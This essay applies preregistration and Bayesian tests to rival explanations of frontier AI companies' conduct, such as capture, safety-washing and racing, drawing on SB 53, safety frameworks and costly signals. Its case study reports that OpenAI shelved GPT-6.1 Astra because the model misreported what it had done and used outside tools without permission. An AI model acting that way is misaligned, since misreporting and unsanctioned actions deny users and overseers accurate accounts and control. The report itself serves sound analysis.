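# Testing claims about AI companies' motives by registering predictions in advance

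## The disputes over AI companies' motives, and what preregistration is

Preregistration means publishing dated predictions, and the rules for judging them, before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers in medicine and psychology adopted it to stop themselves from fitting their claims to their results. It may also help with disputes about why the companies that build the most capable AI systems act as they do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others warn that the technology could do catastrophic harm, but they build it anyway. Some observers think they do this because they want to control the regulators. Others call the warnings publicity, or think the companies are in a race and will not slow down for anything. The companies answer that their warnings are sincere, and that competition limits how far any one of them can act on those warnings.

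A California law shows how people use all of these explanations for the same facts. On 8 September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, a bill regulating the largest AI developers that Governor Gavin Newsom signed later that month. According to Anthropic (2025), the bill required these developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, release summaries of their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protected whistleblowers, set fines for companies that broke their published commitments, and exempted startups and smaller firms.

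KQED reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called Anthropic a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation. Five weeks after Anthropic endorsed the bill, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

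The details of the endorsement do little to settle the dispute over motives. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and several other leading developers already followed. Critics who suspect regulatory capture can reply that a firm loses nothing when a law requires others to do what it already does, and those who suspect a publicity motive can reply that supporting such a law takes little effort. Anthropic's stated reason was that, without a law, developers would be increasingly tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise spoke of a level playing field.

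The exemption for small firms counts against the idea that SB 53 was meant to keep startups out. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also told reporters that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it, and a suspicious reader can take avoiding the accusation as the real reason. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). A sympathetic reader can see this as diligence, while a suspicious one can also see it as proof of how little the law demanded.

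### Capture, safety-washing and racing

Regulatory capture means a company shaping rules or regulators to serve its own interests over the public's. Sacks, the best-known accuser, held Anthropic "principally responsible" for the spread of state AI laws, which he thought were damaging startups. He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

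A year later the same charge came from the opposite direction. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused the company of trying to write its own laws. He first considered a more generous reading, that people with real fears about their technology wanted the government to be able to step in, but dismissed it.

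Sacks saw capture in Anthropic's support for regulation, and Merchant saw it in a bill he thought far too weak. Both could be right, since a company might want heavy rules for others and light ones for itself. But a charge that fits support for strong laws and support for weak ones equally well must be made more specific before any event can count against it. The large companies also don't always want the same rules. In September 2026, Anthropic disagreed with other big technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators, who would assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

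Critics sometimes also use "capture" to mean that investors have taken control of a company's decisions because it will need their money again. Evidence about lobbying does not test that claim, which is about who governs the company. From here on, "capture" means only the shaping of rules and regulators.

Safety-washing means presenting work or promises as safety to gain trust, with little effect on conduct. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made this kind of charge without using the term. He wrote that Anthropic had always presented itself as the company that would push for tough regulation even against its own interests, and that the leaked draft of its AI bill made that pitch "ring hollow". He argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and arguably made it harder to legally stop the release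 of a dangerous model than under existing law. This is evidence of a gap between the company's image and its lobbying, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's technical safety work changes what the company does.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked for the draft, which put published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a circulated bill is an opening request and need not be a company's ideal, but still thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this text as a starting point.

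Racing means putting speed against rivals ahead of precautions the company itself has called necessary. In July 2026, Max Tegmark said the companies acknowledge great risks from superintelligence and "continue racing to build it". Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and grades the companies. The evidence came from the institute's outside reviewers, who found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems came close to stated danger thresholds, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported. Axios also noted that several of the reviewers are prominent voices on AI danger. That matters more for the grades than for the finding about the promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

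Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed to money instead. He described a few unencumbered companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, with Anthropic in the lead, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf granted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine. This concession is important because it means that "racing" mostly describes what a company does, and a company can race whether it is insincere or frightened.

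### The companies' own explanation

The rival explanation is that a company sincerely wants safety but yields when acting alone would make it lose its position. Amodei (2026) gave the fullest statement of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, he argued, but a careful company that refuses to build the technology leaves it to others, possibly to authoritarian states. Anthropic therefore tries to stay at the front and get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". His essay called for slower progress in capabilities and divided the work by who could do it. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Shared limits on speed would require the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries and, in some forms, help from government because of legal obstacles.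 Global measures would require negotiation between states.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admitted a tension in this plan. A leading company has more power to pull the others upward, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He maintained that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company running both races at once draws its rivals into both, and that this is not worthwhile if the "top" is still not safe enough.

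The companies did not make up the constraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by holding back, yet each gains by pressing on whatever the other does. It quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and described a fear among American companies and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead.

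Agreement among the companies is also legally risky. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter competitors from joint safety work even when it is plainly beneficial. Felstead (2026) raised the same problem for a joint pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The companies differ on the remedy. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and promised to help build the means for it. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, not private companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

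All this makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it for any particular company. A company that had never intended to slow down would also cite its rivals, China and antitrust law. And because there is always a rival to blame, a company can excuse nearly any failure this way unless it has said beforehand which sacrifices it would make whatever its rivals do.

By October 2026 the argument had become an exchange of lists. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, of nine things that made him doubt Anthropic. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a revised safety policy that dropped the old unilateral promises to slow or stop, and the draft bill. Amodei answered with a list of costly acts from the same year: support for SB 53, strict filters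 against biological misuse, a delayed model release, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He called the first four of Calvin's items ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled the last three, including the draft bill, better.

Mowshowitz agreed that the acts on Amodei's list had cost Anthropic a good deal, but he thought other considerations had forced the company to take several of them. Amodei himself said that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every one. Neither man had said in advance which acts would count, or how much, so each could choose the events from a full year that suited his case, and anyone else could do the same.

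### Safety frameworks and pause commitments

The companies have, however, said some things in advance about how they will act. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Its core is usually what Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, called an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not ready. His example was a model able to guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Before deploying such a model, the company would have to make sure that even a determined user could not get that advice from it. The company could not even store the model without securing its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, against theft by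 terrorists.

The most demanding part of a safety framework is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if stated safeguards are not in place. Early versions differed in how tightly they bound the companies. OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Anthropic promised to pause as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The "or" allowed Google DeepMind to keep its word without ever pausing, so a forecaster who overlooked it would be making a prediction about a promise the company had not made.

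Anthropic piloted the first such framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral were not among the twelve companies. Sorting the twelve by the halting conditions that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found in each gives this picture:

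| What the framework has conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

These are the versions from late 2025, and at least one company, Anthropic, replaced its policy in 2026. All twelve frameworks contain provisions for revising them. A framework resembles a preregistration in that the company writes down what it will do before it knows what its tests will show. It differs in that the company can rewrite the rule when the condition for acting is close to being met, and the company usually decides whether that condition has been met.

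### Preregistration in medicine and psychology

Scientists had a similar dispute over lists. A drug trial might measure twenty outcomes. If the drug does nothing, and each outcome independently has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" benefit by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who report that one outcome and leave out the other nineteen, a practice called selective reporting, mislead doctors without writing anything false.

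A subtler fault is choosing the test after seeing the data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies of effects that did not exist and allowed four common liberties, such as picking between two outcome measures or adding participants when the first batch gave no significant result. Together the four raised the rate of false findings from the nominal 5% to about 61%. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers make each choice for a reason that seems good at the time, and those reasons tend to favour the answer they hope for.

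Hindsight makes the problem hard to notice in one's own thinking. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

Medicine adopted preregistration first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would consider a new trial for publication only if its sponsors had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients. Psychologists followed in the 2010s, after researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the same results. A typical registration contains the hypothesis, the outcome the researchers will measure, how many participants they will recruit and when they will stop, which data they will exclude, and the statistical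 test they will run. It is dated, and the researchers cannot secretly change it. They can still analyze their data in other ways, as long as readers can tell those analyses from the registered test.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and commits to publishing it whatever the result. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

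Registration does not account for the whole gap. The format also removes the journals' preference for positive results, and many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, some of which the researchers repeating them may have doubted from the start. Still, it is hard to believe that 96% of the hypotheses psychologists tested succeeded, as the literature suggests.

### Predicting conduct and proving motive

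Every fault that preregistration guards against has a parallel in the arguments about AI companies. Calvin and Amodei each reported selectively on the same year. Sacks and Merchant applied opposite tests for capture, both after the company had acted. When a company weakens a promise, nearly everyone later remembers having expected it.

The question is whether people who disagree about these companies' motives can settle some or all of the dispute by writing down beforehand what each explanation predicts and then tracking what happens. They would record the predictions in a register, a dated public list that includes the rules for judging them. Critics and companies would have to meet the same standard. Someone who alleges capture would name the lobbying they expect to see if the company is captured but not if it is sincere, and a company that says it is constrained would name what it will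 do once the constraint is gone.

A register can test predictions about a company's conduct, but it can't show motives directly. If a forecaster who believes AI companies are racing each other correctly predicts that one will release a model before finishing the tests its own framework requires, that is some evidence for the forecaster's view. But the executives may have acted out of greed, or out of fear that a more careless rival would get there first. Companies also seldom have a single motive, especially those with thousands of employees. Evidence about motive comes only when predictions based on one explanation are repeatedly more accurate than those based on its rivals, which requires the explanations to lead to different predictions.

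## Stating rival hypotheses and finding where their predictions differ

A charge about motive, such as regulatory capture, becomes testable once the accuser names a situation and predicts how the company will behave in it. The prediction is useful if safety and profit conflict in that situation and the company could plausibly favor either. Most situations don't meet this condition. Whatever its motive, a company will take a precaution that is cheap and good for business, and almost no company will take one that would bankrupt it.

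The if-then commitments in the companies' own safety frameworks are a good model for wording the predictions. Holden Karnofsky wrote in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that companies can adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether the major risks are imminent, as long as they agree on what certain situations would require. Similarly, people who disagree about why a company acts can still agree on what each explanation would lead them to expect if a given thing happened.

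The statement should specify how much the precaution would cost, whether outsiders would notice if the company skipped it, and whether rivals would bear the same cost, because the four explanations differ on these details.

| Explanation | What the company will do when safety and profit conflict | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Support rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and oppose or weaken rules that bind it, even if they match its own public account of the danger | It spends money and political favour on a rule that costs it more than its rivals |
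| Safety-washing | Take cheap, visible precautions and skip those that are expensive or that nobody outside would notice | It takes an expensive precaution and does not publicise it |
| Racing | Train or release a model before completing precautions it has called necessary, even when waiting would not cost it its position | It waits while a rival catches up |
| Sincere but constrained | Take the precautions it can afford alone, give way when acting alone would cost it its position, and take the precaution after all once its rivals must do the same | It skips a precaution it could afford, or carries on unchanged after the constraint has gone |

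The words "even when waiting would not cost it its position" separate racing from constraint. Without them the two overlap, since a frightened company and a reckless one may both release a model too early. The wording only works if someone defines losing a position in advance, for example as falling six months behind the best model on the market or losing a fifth of annual revenue. If any delay counts as a loss of position, the company can always claim it was constrained.

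The charge of capture also needs care, because Sacks and Merchant meant different things by it. Suppose a bill would require outside audits of the largest developers and let the auditors block a release. Merchant's version of the charge implies that Anthropic will try to remove the auditors' power to block releases. Sacks's version implies that Anthropic will support the audits as long as they hurt smaller firms more than they hurt Anthropic. A critic who holds both views should say which provisions the company will fight and which it will defend.

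### Mixed motives

More than one explanation of a company's behaviour may be true, since its safety researchers may be sincere while its lobbyists seek favourable rules and its product managers watch a competitor's launch date. In *2019 Addendum*, a note to his earlier article on process tracing, Collier (2019) credited Zaks (2017) with showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Process tracing is the close study of the sequence of events in a single case to find out which explanation fits. Besides mutual exclusivity, Zaks distinguished three relations between rival explanations, which she called coincident, congruent and inclusive.

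The calculations below require hypotheses that exclude each other, and a forecaster can meet this requirement by writing out a mixture of motives as a separate hypothesis. A detective with two suspects has at least three hypotheses: the first did it alone, the second did it alone, or one lured the victim to where the other was waiting. For an AI company, the mixture might be "the safety staff decide what to test, but the commercial staff decide the release date whatever the tests show". This is more specific than "the company has mixed motives", and a leaked schedule could refute it.

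Andrew Bennett, a political scientist who helped to formalise process tracing, asks in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* who, if an explanation is true, should have told what to whom, when, and with what effect. Answering this question helps in writing such hypotheses. In a sincere company, a bad test result should reach someone with the authority to stop the release, and should sometimes change the release date. In a safety-washing company, the result may arrive after the date is fixed, or go to a team that can only write about it. Both companies might release the same model on the same day, so only the steps leading up to the release would distinguish them.

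Another way to handle mixtures is to predict a frequency, for example that the company will delay in at least half of the cases in which its safety staff recommend delay. A prediction like this suits an organisation of thousands of people better than a claim about what it "really" wants, but testing it takes many cases, and outsiders see few of them.

Motives also change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this as the "type shift" problem in states. Decision-makers are replaced and individual leaders change their aims, so an honest assurance today may be worth little in a few years. Companies also replace chief executives and take on new investors, so a prediction about a company's motive should include dates and state whether a change of leadership would void it.

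### When several motives predict the same act

All the explanations can account for Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, so more argument about the endorsement will do little to show which is right. Imagining one changed condition at a time is more productive, because it can show where the explanations predict different behavior. Would the company still do the same thing if it brought no publicity, or if it cost ten times as much? Would it still lobby for a rule that applied equally to everyone? Nobody can run these as experiments, but some of these conditions do occur, and a forecaster can watch for them.

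The opposite fault is to make a single accusation that fits contrary actions. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous, then released it with added guardrails. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, saw this sequence as media manipulation by a company "hellbent on racing everyone". He may be right, but if withholding the model counts as hype and releasing it counts as racing, Anthropic has no way to look sincere. To make the accusation testable, Marcus would have to say what a sincere company would have done with the same model, such as how long it would have waited and which tests it would have published first.

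Bennett advises researchers to consider many explanations and to be equally tough on all of them. An investigator who leaves out a plausible explanation will misread the evidence for the others. The four explanations here do not cover everything, and one omission matters for the GPT-6.1 Astra case below.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change someone's mind. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an observation E, its odds form is:

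P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

P(H₁|E) means the probability of H₁ given that E has happened. The left-hand side is the odds between the hypotheses after the observation. The first bracket is the prior odds, which are the odds before the observation. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

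Suppose a company publishes a damaging test result that it could have left out of its report. A critic and a defender agree that the probability of this was 0.4 if the company is sincere and 0.1 if it is safety-washing, a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of sincerity. The critic's odds on sincerity rise from 1:3 to 4:3, or from 25% to about 57%. The defender's odds rise from 3:1 to 12:1, or from 75% to about 92%. They still disagree, but the result has multiplied both their odds by 4. People with opposite views of a company can therefore use the same register if they agree on the likelihood ratios, or at least publish the ones they hold.

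How strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the event happens, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 are as informative as 0.6 and 0.3. When the ratio is 1, even a dramatic observation gives no reason to favor either hypothesis.

An act can fit an explanation and still count against it, which people often overlook when they argue informally. For example, a safety-washing company might have a 60% chance of joining an industry safety body, and a sincere one a 90% chance. If a company joins, a critic who says "that is just what a safety-washer would do" is correct, but should become slightly less confident that the company is safety-washing.

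### Four tests from case-study research

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four types of test, which differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for people who evaluate programmes in English higher education, still uses his scheme. The probabilities below are illustrative, and in each row the forecaster starts out 50% confident in the hypothesis.

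| Test | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | If it is false | Confidence if the evidence appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence supports a hypothesis only weakly. For example, a company is a little more likely to launch a model two days after its main rival if it is racing than if it is not, but launches also coincide by chance.

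A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain plausible. Amodei's promise to open Anthropic to outside evaluators provides such a test for the hypothesis that the company is sincere but constrained. Such a company should almost certainly keep the promise, because doing so needs no cooperation from rivals. Breaking it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, but keeping it would be only weak evidence in favor, because a company that cared mainly about its image could probably keep it too.

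An example of a smoking gun would be an email, released by a court, in which executives agree to announce a new safety team and give it no budget. The email would be strong evidence of safety-washing, because a sincere company would hardly ever produce one. But most safety-washing companies wouldn't produce one either, or would keep it hidden, so its absence doesn't show that a company is sincere. The name comes from a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods.

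A doubly decisive test settles which hypothesis is right, whatever the result. Suppose a company's own tests show that its model has crossed the company's danger threshold, and all of its serious rivals offer to pause if it does too, with inspectors to check. A constrained company would accept, while a racing one would find a reason to refuse. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence of this kind, and this situation has never arisen in AI.

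Some methodologists now prefer explicit probabilities to the four labels. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, used them to rework Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites. Evidence varies continuously in strength, so an item with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 does not clearly belong in any of the four rows. Bennett is more cautious. He thinks the explicit method holds "promise, but not yet proof" of better inference, and notes that even trained researchers make mistakes with Bayesian logic. A register needs the numbers anyway, because predictions can't be scored from the names of the tests. The names are still useful while drafting, since they prompt a forecaster to consider what a failed prediction would mean as well as a successful one.

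### Costly signals

Any company can say it cares about safety. Dewey Murdick, then director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, told Axios (2023) that a developer's "trust me" is a problem if it costs the company nothing. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for an insincere company to imitate.

A little algebra gives the condition. Let T be what a company gains if people believe it is sincere, through customers, recruits or lighter regulation. Let S be the value it places on the extra safety itself, and C the cost of the act. The company acts if T + S is greater than C. For an insincere company S is about zero, so it acts only if T alone is greater than C. The act therefore separates the two companies when

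T < C < T + S.

Suppose a sincere company and an insincere one both value trust at $2 billion, and the sincere one values the added safety at another $3 billion. If the act costs $1 billion, both companies will do it, and observers won't learn which is sincere. If it costs $4 billion, only the sincere company will act. If it costs $6 billion, neither will. Companies that say constraints keep them from acting are claiming to be in this last position, and if they are, their failure to act isn't evidence of insincerity.

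The calculation assumed that trust is worth the same to both companies, but it may not be. Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argued that an aggressive state has more to gain from reassuring its adversaries than a restrained one, because it can exploit them later. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make. Similarly, a company that plans to cut corners may gain more from light regulation than a careful company does. If trust is worth $5 billion to the insincere company in the example, no amount of spending can distinguish the sincere company from it.

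Their argument applies most strongly to costs that an actor bears whatever it does later. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* distinguishes four kinds of cost. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs when it spends money at the outset, for example on testing facilities. Installment costs fall due over time, as with continuing verification of how the company uses its chips. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can recover them through its later conduct, as with some investments in more interpretable models. For judging motive, a commitment that penalizes a company only for breaking it has the advantage of giving even an insincere company a reason to keep it. But the penalty must be larger than the gain from breaking the promise, and a company that expects a market of trillions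 of dollars may be willing to accept some bad headlines.

The CSET report, co-written by Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, includes a case study of AI companies. It covers the system card, a document describing the model's risks, that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Toner and her co-authors thought that researchers had received the card well, but that the hugely popular release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it as a signal of commitment to safety. They gave Anthropic more credit for giving up possible revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. The strength of that signal depends on how much Anthropic expected to earn, which outsiders can only guess. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

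Delay is probably more expensive now. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that developers earn back their spending in the few months before competitors catch up with a new model, so each week of delay leaves less time to earn it back. That makes a long delay a promising signal, but the inequality should use the net cost. If a delayed model brings the company weeks of admiring coverage, or makes customers more eager for it, the net cost may be small or even negative, which is roughly what Marcus suspects of Mythos.

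### Measuring how informative a question is

A forecaster can think of hundreds of questions about a company and needs a way to choose among them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested one method on a different dispute, over whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional prediction records. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. The interview usually moved through successive dates, so the answers formed a branching chain, or conditional tree. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what probability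 of extinction they would give if it happened and if it did not.

From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information. Let U be the ultimate outcome and c the event in the question. Then

VOI = P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c),

where D measures how far the forecaster's probability of U would move from its present value p to a new value p′. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no outcome is p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]. Dividing the VOI by the largest value possible for that forecaster gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer should remove on average. An event that would change everything but will almost certainly not happen scores low.

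The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Even so, the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, removed only about 6% of the uncertainty, and the best platform question removed about 0.3%. The factor of nine is rough, because there were only eight forecasters and they made some of their judgements very quickly. It is also based on how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

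With the illustrative figures for Van Evera's tests, the same measure gives about 3% for the straw in the wind, 14% for the hoop, 7% for the smoking gun and 71% for the doubly decisive test. The hoop test scores higher than the smoking gun here because incriminating emails seldom come to light. The 71% is misleading because the doubly decisive test takes place only if the rivals offer to pause. If there is a 2% chance of such an offer under either hypothesis, the question's value drops to about 1.4%, less than that of the straw in the wind. A register made up of questions about dramatic, improbable events would therefore teach its readers very little. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to propose such events, and critics of AI companies are likely to do so as well.

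The institute's researchers devised a second measure, the value of discrimination, for disagreements between two people. It estimates how much closer the answer to a question should bring them. The result can be negative. If a critic would take a withheld model as proof of hype and a defender would take it as proof of care, learning that the company withheld one will drive them further apart. This may be the more useful measure for disputes about motive. Neither measure solves the problem that the question of a company's sincerity, unlike that of extinction by 2100, has no date by which it will be settled. Forecasters can get around this by making the ultimate question about a late and important act, such as whether by 2030 the company will have halted a model when its own framework required it.

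### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

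Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

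Suppose a forecaster gives this decision a probability of 0.30 if OpenAI is sincere but constrained, 0.10 if it is safety-washing and 0.05 if it is racing. These numbers are illustrative. Even a sincere company would usually patch such a model and release it, hence the modest 0.30. Capture is left out because it concerns rules and regulators, and the decision says little about either. With equal priors of one third, the priors cancel, and each posterior is the likelihood divided by the sum of all three, 0.45:

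| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere but constrained | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Safety-washing | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Racing | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it proves little, because the forecaster chose the likelihoods after learning what OpenAI had done. A critic could choose different ones, and nothing in the record shows which set is better. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had new products to sell in the meantime. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and shelving a model made that call look serious.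 The critic might therefore assign likelihoods of 0.20 to sincerity, 0.30 to safety-washing and 0.10 to racing. The posteriors then become 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, which makes safety-washing the most probable hypothesis.

Hindsight can bias the choice of event just as easily. The shelved model attracts attention because it is unusual, but the three models OpenAI released that month are also evidence about whether it is racing. Someone who updates on the cancellation and ignores the releases is reporting selectively, even if they give every number honestly.

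The other three explanations leave out ordinary quality control. A model that lies about its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product, and a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might withdraw it to avoid angry customers and lawsuits. If quality control gets the same likelihood as sincerity, 0.30, and all four explanations start at a probability of one quarter, then sincerity and quality control each end at 0.40, with safety-washing at 0.13 and racing at 0.07. The evidence can't distinguish sincerity from quality control. A better test would be whether the company withdraws a model that customers would love and that fails only on a danger they would never notice, such as its ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

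For the episode to provide real evidence, forecasters would have had to publish a question in the summer of 2026, such as whether OpenAI would cancel a planned release by the end of the year and cite its own safety tests. Supporters of each explanation would have had to give their probabilities at the same time. Even then, a likelihood ratio of 3 between sincerity and safety-washing is only modest evidence. A firm conclusion would need several observations, which the example register for 2027 combines.

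### What secrecy does to missing evidence

OpenAI confirmed its decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders don't know how many other models OpenAI or its rivals have quietly dropped, or how many they have released over the objections of their safety staff. This matters because several of the tests above rely on outsiders noticing that something did not happen.

TASO borrows an example from Bennett and his co-author Jeffrey Checkel. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there is none, because the search would almost certainly have found it. Outsiders can search an AI company much less thoroughly. Suppose that a racing company has a 90% chance of overruling its safety staff at least once in a year, and a constrained one a 30% chance. If the public always heard about it, a year without such news would have a probability of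 0.10 under racing and 0.70 under constraint. A forecaster who started at even odds would then put racing at about 13%. If the public hears about only one case in ten, those probabilities become 0.91 and 0.97, and the forecaster would only drop to about 48%.

Secrecy also distorts the public evidence, because companies choose what to reveal. A safety-washing company will publicize its sacrifices, while a sincere one may keep some of them private. Suppose the illustrative figures for GPT-6.1 Astra are the chances that OpenAI would shelve the model, 0.30 if it is sincere and 0.10 if it is safety-washing. Suppose also that the public would learn of the decision 50% of the time if OpenAI is sincere and 95% of the time if it is safety-washing. The chances that the public learns of a shelving are then 0.15 and 0.095, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6.

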